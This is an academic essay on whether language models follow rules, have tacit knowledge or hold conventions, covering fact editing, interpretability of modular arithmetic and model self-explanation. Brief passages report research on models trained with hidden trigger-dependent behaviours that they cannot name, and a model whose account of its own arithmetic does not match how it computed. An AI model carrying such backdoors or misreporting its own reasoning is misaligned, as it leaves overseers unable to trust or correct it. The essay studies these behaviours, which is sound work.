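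The philosopher Martin Davies tried in 1990 to describe such a middle position between mere conformity and an explicitly represented rule. He called it tacit knowledge. Budding explains his three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin":

1. *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs must represent something. Here they are sentences about sights and names of cities.
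2. *Causal systematicity.* If several transitions from input to output share a pattern, a single mechanism must be responsible for all of them. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" both lead to "Paris", and one component should explain both.
3. *Syntactic structure.* The inputs that belong to the pattern must share some property that engages this mechanism. ("Syntactic" refers here to physical properties of the input, such as a pattern of activity, and has nothing to do with grammar.)

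The second condition is the most important, and the mail filter shows what it requires. A table could replace the formula by listing a verdict for every combination of up to 100 links and up to 100 earlier messages. It would have 10,201 entries and give exactly the same verdicts. Changing one weight in the formula, from −0.7 to −1.05, alters the rule throughout. The filter then flags a message unless the recipient has written to the sender more than twice for every link, rather than more than three times. Making the same change in the table would require editing 833 entries separately, because each entry determines only one verdict. The formula and the table conform to the same rule, but only the formula has a structure that corresponds to it.

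Budding presents this kind of intervention as an answer to Quine. Rules that fit the behaviour equally well may still differ in whether anything in the system corresponds to them, and we can test this by altering the system. The test also offers a partial reply to Kripke's sceptic. A device that computes quus must contain something sensitive to whether a number has reached 57, which a device that only adds does not need. Someone who examined the parts could therefore tell the two devices apart without trying a number above 56. But examining the parts would not show whether a device computes addition or a function that departs from it only for numbers too long for the device to handle. Nor would it show which function the device should compute.

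Some philosophers object to calling this knowledge. Knowing the capital of France seems to require the concept of a capital, and a system can satisfy Davies's conditions without having any concepts. Budding keeps the word because the technical literature uses it, and leaves open whether the systems know anything in a fuller sense. She also distinguishes tacit rules that people might be able to put into words after enough work on the network from those whose structure no description would fit, even in principle.

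### Davies's doubt and Budding's answer

Davies did not think that neural networks met his conditions. In an old-fashioned program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs, but in a network, the activity produced by "coffee" differs somewhat between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs share no exact property, nothing guarantees that they engage the same mechanism. The third condition therefore fails, and so does the second. Davies concluded that descriptions of networks in terms of tacit knowledge are only approximately true.

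Budding replies that the third condition is too strict. Language models convert each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings of "coffee" in different contexts are close but not identical. She proposes that closeness is enough, as long as it makes the model process similar inputs in the same way.

That proviso matters because words can be close to different degrees and for many reasons. "Paris" and "Berlin" have similar embeddings because both are European capitals, yet the imaginary network has to distinguish them. So the embeddings alone do not establish that all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower go through one mechanism and those about the Brandenburg Gate go through another. Budding accepts that it is hard to confirm directly that the pathways are the same, and relies on experiments that intervene in the network.

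### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Her main evidence is an experiment that Kevin Meng and three colleagues published in 2022, using early language models such as GPT-J, to find out where a model stores a fact like the location of the Eiffel Tower. First they disturbed the activity inside the network until it no longer produced the right answer. Then they restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. Certain modules in the middle layers were especially important. The researchers suggested that these modules work like a store of keys and values, where the key is a landmark's name and the value is its properties, including its location.

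They then calculated a change to the weights of one such module to attach a new value to an old key. In one of Budding's examples, the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location in the model to Berlin, and the model then describes passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The researchers measured whether the model also gave the new answer when they rephrased the question, and whether its unrelated answers stayed the same. Scores on both measures were high but not perfect.

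If the model had memorized each sentence about the tower separately, as in the table of verdicts, changing one would not have changed the others. The result suggests a common mechanism, and Budding concludes that at least some language models probably have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. She calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to rephrased questions, and some affected unrelated answers, perhaps because the same nodes take part in many processes.

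Peter Hase and colleagues raised a more serious difficulty in 2023. When they repeated the work, edits in other places succeeded about as well as edits in the place where the fact was supposed to be. Similarly, we can make the mail filter let the doctor's letter through by lowering the bias from 0.3 to −0.1 or by raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4, and the two changes have the same effect on every message. So we cannot infer from a successful edit that the edited part produced the old answer, and for Davies's purposes we need to know what produced it.

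It is also uncertain how far an edit spreads. Somebody who came to believe that the tower was in Berlin would conclude that it is in Germany and no longer stands near the Seine. The remark about the Brandenburg Gate is a consequence of this kind. But the two measures covered rephrased questions and unrelated facts, so high scores on them do not show how regularly such consequences follow. The edited mechanism might correspond to the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, or to something cruder, such as a tendency to mention Berlin after the words "Eiffel Tower", and both fit the scores. The problem that many rules fit the same behaviour therefore also arises for the mechanism, although further experiments could narrow the choice.

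### Whether chatbots follow rules or only conform to them

Davies's conditions concern what is inside a system, but many philosophers think that following a rule takes something more, or something else. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, distinguish three cases. A system follows a rule explicitly if it knows that this is the right rule and applies it. It follows a rule implicitly if it follows the rule without knowing that it does. Or it may only appear to follow a rule, as the Earth appears to follow the law of gravity. Human speakers rarely follow rules of language explicitly, so the dispute about chatbots is over whether they follow these rules implicitly or only appear to.

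Janović and Babič base their discussion on Paul Horwich's theory of meaning, in which each word has a law of use that describes when speakers accept sentences containing it. The law is idealized, like the gas laws, and individual speakers may depart from it. A speaker can follow it implicitly without being able to formulate or understand it. By that standard chatbots seem to qualify, since training has built the typical use of words into their weights. But one could then ask why dancing bees do not count as following rules too. Horwich considered a further condition, that a rule-follower corrects herself by acting against her first inclination when it departs from the rule. Janović and Babič think chatbots do badly on this condition, because a chatbot revises its answer only when a user prompts it to.

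Chatbots can now correct some of their own mistakes. Tanswell and Berg note that current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, or produce several answers and select the best. A model of this kind can write down a wrong sum, then rework and replace it without prompting. This shows that one process can override another, but it leaves open which rule the second process follows. A model whose checking process computed quus would replace 125 with 5. According to Janović and Babič, Horwich also doubted whether self-correction was necessary for following a rule.

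Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that no amount of regular behaviour is enough to count as following a rule. He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who rejected two accounts of rule-following. Regulism says that following a rule always means consulting a formulation of it, which leads to a regress like the one in Carroll's dialogue. Regularism says that following a rule is just behaving regularly, which leaves no difference between being bound by a rule and happening to conform to it. Brandom argued instead that rules exist in a practice in which people hold one another to account. When we tell a speaker that she is wrong, we treat her as committed to a claim that she must defend or withdraw.

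Developers also correct chatbots by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Sambrotta argues that this only adjusts statistical patterns in the choice of words and does not bring the chatbot into a practice in which participants owe each other reasons. Sambrotta concludes that the chatbot only simulates assertions.

Sambrotta's argument from training is the weaker part of his case. Wilfrid Sellars, on whom Janović and Babič also draw, thought that children first learn language by conditioning. Adults reward some patterns and discourage others, and only later can the child treat the patterns as obligations. If norms can grow out of conditioning in children, then training a model by a kind of conditioning does not rule them out. Sambrotta's argument about what happens after training is stronger. A speaker who cannot back up her claims loses credibility with the people around her,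 and her later claims count for less. He would say that a chatbot can withdraw a statement when challenged, but that it never had such credibility to lose.

Brandom's theory does not settle the matter by itself. It explains the meaning of a sentence by its role in inferences, and Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that the theory suits the way language models work. It may describe the connections between a model's sentences well even if the model takes no part in the practice that gave those sentences their meaning.

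On either view in this dispute, a chatbot has no rule of its own that could be a new convention. Horwich's theory allows that chatbots implicitly follow laws of use, but these would be the laws of the community whose text they learned from. According to Sambrotta, chatbots follow no rules at all.

### Proofs written by models

Tanswell and Berg use the story of quus to make a practical argument that mathematicians could not accept language models' proofs on trust, even if the models became as reliable at proving theorems as anyone could wish. A model learns from finitely many examples, and it may have extrapolated from them to a concept that differs from ours in cases nobody has tried. For instance, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5. Testing the model on 2 + 2 would not expose this. The argument requires only that a model's use of a symbol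 could differ from mathematicians' use, and does not assume that models follow rules.

Tanswell and Berg's doubt is specific to models, although human mathematicians also learn from finitely many examples. They argue that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows deviant concepts are rare among people and easy to correct. Models, by contrast, have already made strange and unpredictable errors. Trusting a model's proof is therefore more like trusting the Miller–Rabin test, which can make the probability that a number is prime as high as one likes but cannot prove that it is prime.

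This reply mixes two considerations, the strange errors models make and the differences between models and humans in biology and culture. The errors are evidence about particular models, and much of what Tanswell and Berg cite concerns GPT-4 and its predecessors, so this evidence counts for less as models improve. The difference in biology will remain, but the difference in culture is only partial, since models learn mathematics from what mathematicians have written.

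Tanswell and Berg expect that having people check the proofs will work badly. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the thinking and a person watches for mistakes. People are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and errors become rarer as models improve. Experienced referees also know where human authors tend to go wrong, but a model may make a mistake in a routine passage that any competent mathematician would get right.

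Proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof, however long, only if every step follows by the stated rules of a formal language, whatever produced the steps. If a model had the deviant concept of 2 + 2, the checker would reject the proof at line 1,389. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who holds that the unreliability of language models does not matter when they write formal proofs of theorems that people have already stated.

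They answer that most proofs are in ordinary mathematical language, so something, most likely another language model, has to translate them before the checker can use them. The translator might introduce an error into a valid proof. Worse, it might turn the theorem into something trivial, which the checker would then correctly accept. If people have to check the translation, they are reverse centaurs again.

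This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to run the existing literature through a checker, but not in the case Ringer describes, where people state the theorem formally and the model writes the formal proof directly. They then have to make sure that the statement and its definitions mean what they intended, which is usually much less work than following the proof. Once the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is proved, whichever concept of addition the model had.

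Kripke's argument applies to machines, including the proof checker. But the checker's designers wrote down the rules of inference it is supposed to apply. Those rules set a standard for what counts as a malfunction, which the model's weights could not do. A mathematician who suspects a malfunction can run the proof again on other hardware.

### From tacit knowledge to convention

A model conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, and it has tacit knowledge of the rule if a common structure also produces those outputs. Someone who knows about this structure can predict what will happen if it changes, and has better reason to expect the pattern to continue in new cases. In the horse pictures, looking for the structure would have revealed that the model relied on the watermark before this caused errors on other pictures. So a learned rule can be more than an observer's description, even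 if nobody has stated it.

Meeting Davies's conditions is not enough to make a rule a convention. The conditions concern one system, and a network that nobody had ever used could meet them. A convention also requires that other speakers or systems act in the same way, and that another rule would have served as well.

They also don't make the rule correct, as the edited model shows. Suppose that Budding is right and that the model had tacit knowledge of a rule connecting the Eiffel Tower with Paris. After a fully successful edit, it has tacit knowledge, in the same sense, of a rule connecting the tower with Berlin. If tacit knowledge were enough to give a rule the authority of a convention, the model's new statements about the tower would be true by its own convention. But they are false, because the tower is still in Paris. The model's output counts against the reply that the edit made "Berlin"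 mean Paris, since the model describes Berlin as the city with the Brandenburg Gate.

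## Whether a learned rule can be put into words afterwards

Quine granted that people may act on a convention first and formulate it later. A late formulation is still useful, because newcomers can learn from it, people who disagree about a case can consult it, and a bridge player can use it to explain a bid to the opponents. If nobody could ever formulate a rule, it would be hard to say what the parties were supposed to have agreed on, so unstated conventions are easiest to defend when somebody could state them. A learned rule that nobody could state would therefore be a poor candidate for a convention, though being statable isn't enough to make it one, as the example of Kepler's laws showed.

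The mail filter's rule can be put into words, because a little algebra turned its three weights into a sentence about links and earlier messages. With larger networks, researchers have studied the weights and internal activity to find out how a network computes its outputs, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. When a model produces language, they have also asked it what rule it follows.

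### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known success in working out a learned rule from a network's weights. The small network was trained to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, and on a dial with 113 numbers instead of 12, 100 + 20 comes to 7. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, with a single layer. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size.

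There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got the training pairs right and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so a memorized list could no longer explain its answers. According to the researchers, it had learned to do the following:

1. *Place the numbers on a circle.* Imagine a circle with 113 equally spaced marks. The network puts the number a at the point 14 × a marks from the start, going round as often as necessary. It represents this point by the cosine and sine of its angle.
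2. *Add the angles.* Two identities from school trigonometry give the point for a + b: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Full turns drop out by themselves, so 120 and 7 are the same point.
3. *Compare the result with every possible answer.* The score of each candidate c is the cosine of the angle between the point for a + b and the point for c. The cosine is 1, its highest value, when the two points coincide.

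One circle does not separate the candidates well. For 100 + 20, the correct answer 7 scores 1, but 15 scores 0.998, because 15 is eight steps past 7 and eight steps of 14 marks end one mark short of a full turn. The network therefore used five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks, and added the scores. If all five counted equally, 7 would score 5 and 15 would score about 1.4.

This description accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The good fit might still have been a coincidence, so the researchers also tested the description by altering the network. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores made the loss much higher. Removing everything except the five circles reduced the loss by 70%, so the network did its task slightly better when it was made to match the description.

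The researchers chose the task, so they already had a short statement of the network's answers, "a + b modulo 113". They discovered how the network computes those answers. Predicting the answers doesn't require knowing about the circles, but the circles are evidence that one structure produces all the answers, as tacit knowledge of a rule requires.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this description covered what went into and came out of the network's main layer of nodes, but not how the layer turned one into the other. The paper studied similar networks and found that their nodes work like a method of estimating the area under a curve by dividing it into narrow rectangles and adding up their areas. Each node supplies one rectangle, and the exact area is proportional to the cosine score. The result held for another 150 networks.

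### The clock and the pizza

A second network can give the same answers by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. They called the method of adding angles the Clock. In some networks they changed the attention mechanism, which determines how much each input contributes to the next step, so that all inputs always contributed equally. These networks seemed to use another method, called the Pizza.

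The Pizza method can be explained with an ordinary clock face. It finds the point halfway between the two numbers being added. On the clock, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4, and their halfway points all lie on the straight line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can get the sum from the line nearest to the halfway point, like checking which slice of a pizza the point falls in. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but the halfway point of both pairs is the centre.

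With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Under the Pizza method, the right answer should therefore score lower when the two numbers being added are far apart. In one of the altered networks, a formula that includes this drop explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Using several circles made up for this weakness, and the network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

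Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work.

Other researchers then disputed the difference between the Clock and the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies both. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. They analyzed together all the nodes that belong to one circle. In both published networks, two coordinates captured more than 99% of the variation in these nodes' inputs, and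 the points formed the same flat disc, the pattern that halfway points make. They concluded that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

If they are right, the standard account of how networks add was partly wrong, although nobody had been wrong about the sums themselves. A description of a network's method is a hypothesis that later evidence can correct. Grammarians can also misdescribe a language, so the underlying rule may still be a convention. But the description is not a stipulative definition, because an experiment cannot show that a stipulation was mistaken.

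Researchers can also overlook a short description if they use the wrong concepts. Networks learned to multiply modulo a prime number as successfully as they learned to add, but their internal activity looked like a mixture of every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the activity with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, a few frequencies stand out, and the networks turn out to be converting multiplication into addition.

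Multiplication modulo 7 shows how this is possible. The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we can write them as 3² and 3³, add the exponents and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct because 12 is 5 modulo 7. A network that represents numbers by these exponents, called discrete logarithms, can multiply by adding on a circle. The trigonometric approach to addition also seems to be common outside transformers that read symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that receives and produces the numbers as pictures.

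### Arithmetic as a collection of partial rules

Each of these networks learned a single task that can be stated briefly and exactly, whereas a language model learns arithmetic as a small part of predicting text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, answered simple problems such as 226 − 68.

The researchers first looked for the components that mattered. While the model was working on 226 − 68, they replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the two answers. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, the components they identified accounted for 96% of its performance. In each of the later layers, about 200 nodes (1.5%) were enough.

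Many of these nodes responded to a recognizable pattern in the numbers. One was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. No single node of this kind determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose a second node raises the scores of numbers between 140 and 160, and a third raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. Then 158, the correct answer, is the only number whose score all three raise. The researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important nodes for each operation into such types, and concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized table.

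One could write all of this down, but the result would be a very long list of partial rules with a strength for each, and it would not be exact. The researchers counted a node as following a pattern if the problems that activated it most overlapped with those the pattern predicted by more than 60%, so the label for a node may be wrong for many individual problems. They had also searched for the important components using only problems that the model answered correctly. A complete statement of the model's rule would have to predict its wrong answers as well. (These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do arithmetic differently.)

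A network that predicts accurately may not contain the law that people would use to make the same predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. Under Newton's law of gravitation, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They used a program to search for short formulas that fit the model's outputs. The formulas it found did not resemble Newton's law, and they changed from one sample of simulated solar systems to another.

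This experiment shows the risk of choosing a statement of a model's rule because it fits the behaviour so far. Somebody who summarized the model's predictions as "it follows Newton's law" would have been right about the positions but wrong about the forces. The experiment does not rule out a short statement of how the model predicts orbits, since Kepler's laws describe a planet's path without mentioning force and the model may have learned something similar.

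### What a short statement guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much can be learned about a network from a description of it. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which the networks did with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The method is easy to describe. The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number that is three higher gets about 40 times as much.

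The researchers then used this description to prove that the networks' accuracy could not be below a certain level. One can always prove the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A good description should make a shorter proof possible, because it allows one to deal with many inputs at once. For each group of inputs, the proof assumes the worst about anything the description leaves out. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs, and these four show the pattern:

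| How the proof proceeds | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's main parts and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the inputs further and check the worst case in each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

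The 70.2% is only what the shorter proof can guarantee. The network also gets almost all of the other 29.8% of inputs right, but the proof cannot rule out errors there. The weights contain many small irregularities that the description does not mention. In practice these hardly affect the answers, but nobody has a short explanation of why their effects do not accumulate, so the proof has to assume that they do. Gross and colleagues found that descriptions closer to what the network does gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats proofs of this kind as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

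From the sentence about links and earlier messages, we can work out how the mail filter will classify every possible message. The sentence about attention and copying explains the larger network well, but we have to go back to the weights to find out which inputs are exceptions. This network has only one layer and does a task that a child could do. A short description of a large language model's behaviour will probably guarantee even less, unless researchers find a way to handle the irregularities.

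### Asking the model

Researchers can also ask a language model for its rule, which is much easier than studying its weights. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested this with simple rules for sorting texts into two groups. They wrote the rules themselves, so they could check the models' explanations. They selected tasks that a model had learned to do well, including on unfamiliar kinds of input, and asked it to state the rule in its own words. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3. In one test, GPT-3 completely failed to state seven of ten rules that it could apply, even after further training on correct explanations.

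A model can apply a rule without being able to state it. Even a correct statement may not describe how the model sorts examples. If the examples are in the prompt, the model can infer a rule from them, as any reader could.

Another experiment suggests that the rule a model learns can differ from the formula researchers use to describe it. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task that psychologists had used with people. The models had to infer the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy" from labelled examples. An object might be wudsy, for instance, if it is blue or small, but not both. The language models matched people's behaviour at least as well as the best earlier models, which build up rules from "and", "or" and "not". But the two kinds of model made different predictions about which rules people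 infer. Similar labels are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the researchers' formula.

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on choices in which it always took the riskier option, without any text that described this tendency. They then asked the model about itself in a new conversation, with no examples in the prompt, and it described itself as bold and inclined to take risks. Another model, which they had trained to write code with security flaws, described its code as insecure. Neither model could have inferred its tendency from the prompt, so training must have made the information available.

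But describing a tendency falls short of stating a rule. No one could predict from "I take risks" which of two particular bets the model will choose. Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave unusually only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Some of these models could tell that their behaviour depended on a trigger, but when asked directly, they could not normally say what it was, and a statement of the rule would have to include it.

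A model can also give a correct rule that it does not use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

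When a model gives a sum and then explains that it carried digits from one column to the next, it is describing the method people learn at school, which its training text must have contained many explanations of. The model's own method of adding developed because it helped to predict the right numbers, and nothing in that process required the model to describe it. The explanation would be more trustworthy if the model had written out the carrying before giving the answer, because those digits would then have been among the inputs to its next step.

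To test only whether a model's statement fits its behaviour, we can give the statement to somebody who has never seen the model's outputs and compare their verdicts on new cases with the model's. Another model could take that person's place. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to several models without giving them any sample sentences. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, though some models did much better than others. The carrying explanation would pass such a test easily, since anyone who adds by carrying will also get 95, even though the model didn't get its answer that way.

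### Whether networks contain rules that people could state

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and any regularity has a description shorter than a list of all the cases. On this view, interpretability researchers are looking for something that really exists, and their explanations of it can be right or wrong.

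Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's internal activity. For this sum, the explanation that Claude carried the 1 is only behaviourally faithful.

A regularity may exist without people being able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognize this and introduce a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true. That may be a good reason for researchers to adopt it as a working assumption, but it is not evidence that the conjecture is true. The evidence comes from cases such as modular addition, which are much simpler than a language model.

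They also accept that some networks may rely on memorized answers or faulty heuristics, and that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. It depends on the concepts people have, as the case of multiplication showed, and on how much precision they need. Somebody who wants a rough idea of how a network finds the largest number can stop at attention and copying, but a guarantee requires more detail.

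Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, doubt that language, the most important thing language models learn, has rules at all. By a rule they mean a general pattern that applies regardless of context, with slots that any word of the right category can fill. One such rule might be that a colour word followed by a noun refers to things of that kind in that colour. This works for "green cube", but green tea is more yellow than green, and a green card gives its holder a route to American citizenship. General rules also allow too much. A rule that allows "Give him the book" would also allow "Explain him the problem", which English speakers avoid.

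One proposal is that speakers know hundreds of thousands of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function. Some are fixed phrases, and others have slots that only certain words fit comfortably. For example, people understand "three rest stops ago" as a time because it follows the pattern "a period of time + ago". Constructions are sensitive to context, frequency and similarity, and they influence one another. So a language model that fails to follow a strict rule may be handling language as people do.

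These examples are convincing evidence against the idea that a few exceptionless rules determine what sentences mean. People can still state some of a language's patterns. Dictionaries have an entry for "green card", and Weissweiler and colleagues state several patterns themselves. They also accept that some constructions may be much like rules, and that mathematics, logic and programming languages depend on symbolic rules. But the examples make it unlikely that anyone could describe a whole language both briefly and exactly.

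The two views are therefore largely compatible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could be right that a language model contains structure that researchers can describe, even if a description of the model's English would have to be as long as a large reference work and still be approximate. They disagree with Weissweiler and colleagues only if "human-understandable" means that a person could grasp the whole description at once.

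The case against rules also does not count against unstated conventions. The meaning of "green card" is a clear example of a convention, because speakers share the usage and another colour would have served as well. A language may consist largely of small conventions like this one, each easy to state, though nobody could state them all. But these conventions belong to English speakers, and the model only conforms to them.

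### When the statement and the weights disagree

Some learned rules, such as the mail filter's, can be put into a short statement that gives exactly the same results as the weights. Nanda and colleagues' network came close, since "a + b modulo 113" predicted nearly all of its answers once it had finished learning.

For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the same network mainly memorized the training pairs. An exact statement of its behaviour at that stage would probably have had to list most of its answers one by one. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built the method with the circles, while its accuracy on other pairs stayed low. The memorized answers then faded, because training penalized large weights and the circles needed less weight than memorization. The task and the training examples were the same throughout, so neither determines whether a network's rule can be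 stated briefly.

It is difficult to show that every short statement of a particular rule is only approximate, because someone may still find better concepts for it. But rules with no short exact statement must exist. Suppose someone gives each of the 12,769 pairs a random answer between 0 and 112. There are 113^12769 possible lists of answers, vastly more than there are short sentences, so almost all of the lists have no short exact description. A network that memorized one of these would have a definite rule, but people could state it exactly only in a text about as long as the list.

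A large language model probably contains a mixture, which may include exact rules for a few narrow tasks, approximate rules for much of its grammar and arithmetic, and memorized facts that follow from no rule. For some of its other behaviour, the weights may be the only exact description.

If a learned rule has a short, exact statement, people can teach it, appeal to it and decide whether to keep it, as they can with any convention they have formulated. They can also use the statement in place of the weights without changing any verdict. An approximate statement will sometimes give a different verdict from the weights, so people have to decide which counts as the rule. They can choose the statement, which makes the model wrong in those cases, or the weights, which makes the statement only a summary and means that anyone who needs to be certain has to run the model.

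Written statements of human conventions are often approximate too. No grammar book covers everything speakers do, but speakers can discuss a doubtful case and then add to the book. A weights file already determines a verdict for every case, including those nobody has thought about, and the verdict comes without a reason that people could discuss. If the weights are the only exact version of the rule, people can still agree to accept whatever the model outputs, but they would be agreeing on a way of getting verdicts without knowing what rule they had accepted.

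Even the small mail filter can cause this problem if the company describes it carelessly. Suppose the company tells its customers that the filter stops messages from strangers that are full of links. This description is easy to understand and right about most of the junk. But the filter also stops the letter from the doctor's office, which contains no links. A customer who relied on the description would have no reason to look for the letter in the junk folder.

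## Whether anything in a model is true by definition

Even a learned rule that people can state exactly may be about either words or the world. A language model reliably completes "All bachelors are" with "unmarried" and "Paris is in" with "France". To English speakers, these seem to be different kinds of sentence. Someone who denies that Paris is in France is wrong about geography, but someone who claims to have met a married bachelor has probably misunderstood a word. If anything is true by definition for a model, the model should treat the two sentences in correspondingly different ways. Many philosophers doubt that the sentences differ in kind even for people.

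### Quine's circle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) explains how Frege made the distinction precise. A sentence is analytic if exchanging synonyms turns it into a truth of logic. "All pediatricians are doctors" becomes "All doctors that specialize on children are doctors", which stays true if we replace its words consistently, as in "All cats that chase mice are cats". Philosophers call "All pediatricians are rich" synthetic because exchanging synonyms cannot turn it into a truth of logic, since its truth also depends on what pediatricians earn.

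Quine attacked the analytic-synthetic distinction in his 1951 essay *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* by asking what makes two expressions synonyms. A dictionary doesn't explain this, because lexicographers only report the synonyms they find in use. Nor is it enough that we can exchange two expressions without making a true sentence false. If all creatures with hearts had kidneys, and vice versa, we could exchange "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" in ordinary statements about animals, although they differ in meaning. We could exclude such pairs by requiring that the exchange also work in sentences that begin with "necessarily". It is necessary that bachelors are unmarried, but not that creatures with hearts have kidneys. However, this requirement helps only if we understand "necessarily" as something like "analytically", which is the notion we were trying to explain.

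Quine also rejected defining an analytic sentence as one that no observation could count against. If a thermometer gives an unexpectedly low reading, the water may be colder than we thought, the thermometer may be broken, or we may be wrong about some of the physics involved. Observations test many beliefs together, and we have some choice about which to give up. Quine held that we could keep any sentence if we changed enough others, and that we might give up any sentence, even a law of logic. He pictured beliefs as a web, with some closer to the edge, where experience affects them more directly. "Bachelors are unmarried" would then differ from "Paris is in France" only in degree.

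This explanation doesn't fit all the examples. Nobody is going to give up "There have been black dogs", but we can easily imagine it being false. "A fortnight is two weeks" matters much less to us, and people could change the meaning of "fortnight" tomorrow. It differs because we would hardly know what to make of somebody who denied it. Quine's critics still have to explain where this difference comes from, which the encyclopedia describes as the problem of telling a dictionary from an encyclopedia.

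### Text without labels

Training does not separate conventions from facts, which seems to support Quine's view. Arai and Tsugawa point out that "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" both appear in a model's training text with no indication that only the first is true by definition. They use this to defend the theory that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in inferences. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that this theory makes being dangerous part of what "brown cow" means. Arai and Tsugawa reply that the objection relies on the distinction between conventions and facts, which Quine rejected, and that models work without it.

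*Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025) describes a distinction between "meaning postulates", which record the developers' choice of terms, and claims that evidence could refute. Developers who write a database by hand can label each entry as one or the other. But Quine argued that even an openly stipulated truth loses its special status once it becomes part of a theory, because its artificial origin "does not linger as a localized quality". The same is true of training. A dictionary entry and a travel guide both adjust the same weights, and the weights don't show which text caused which adjustment.

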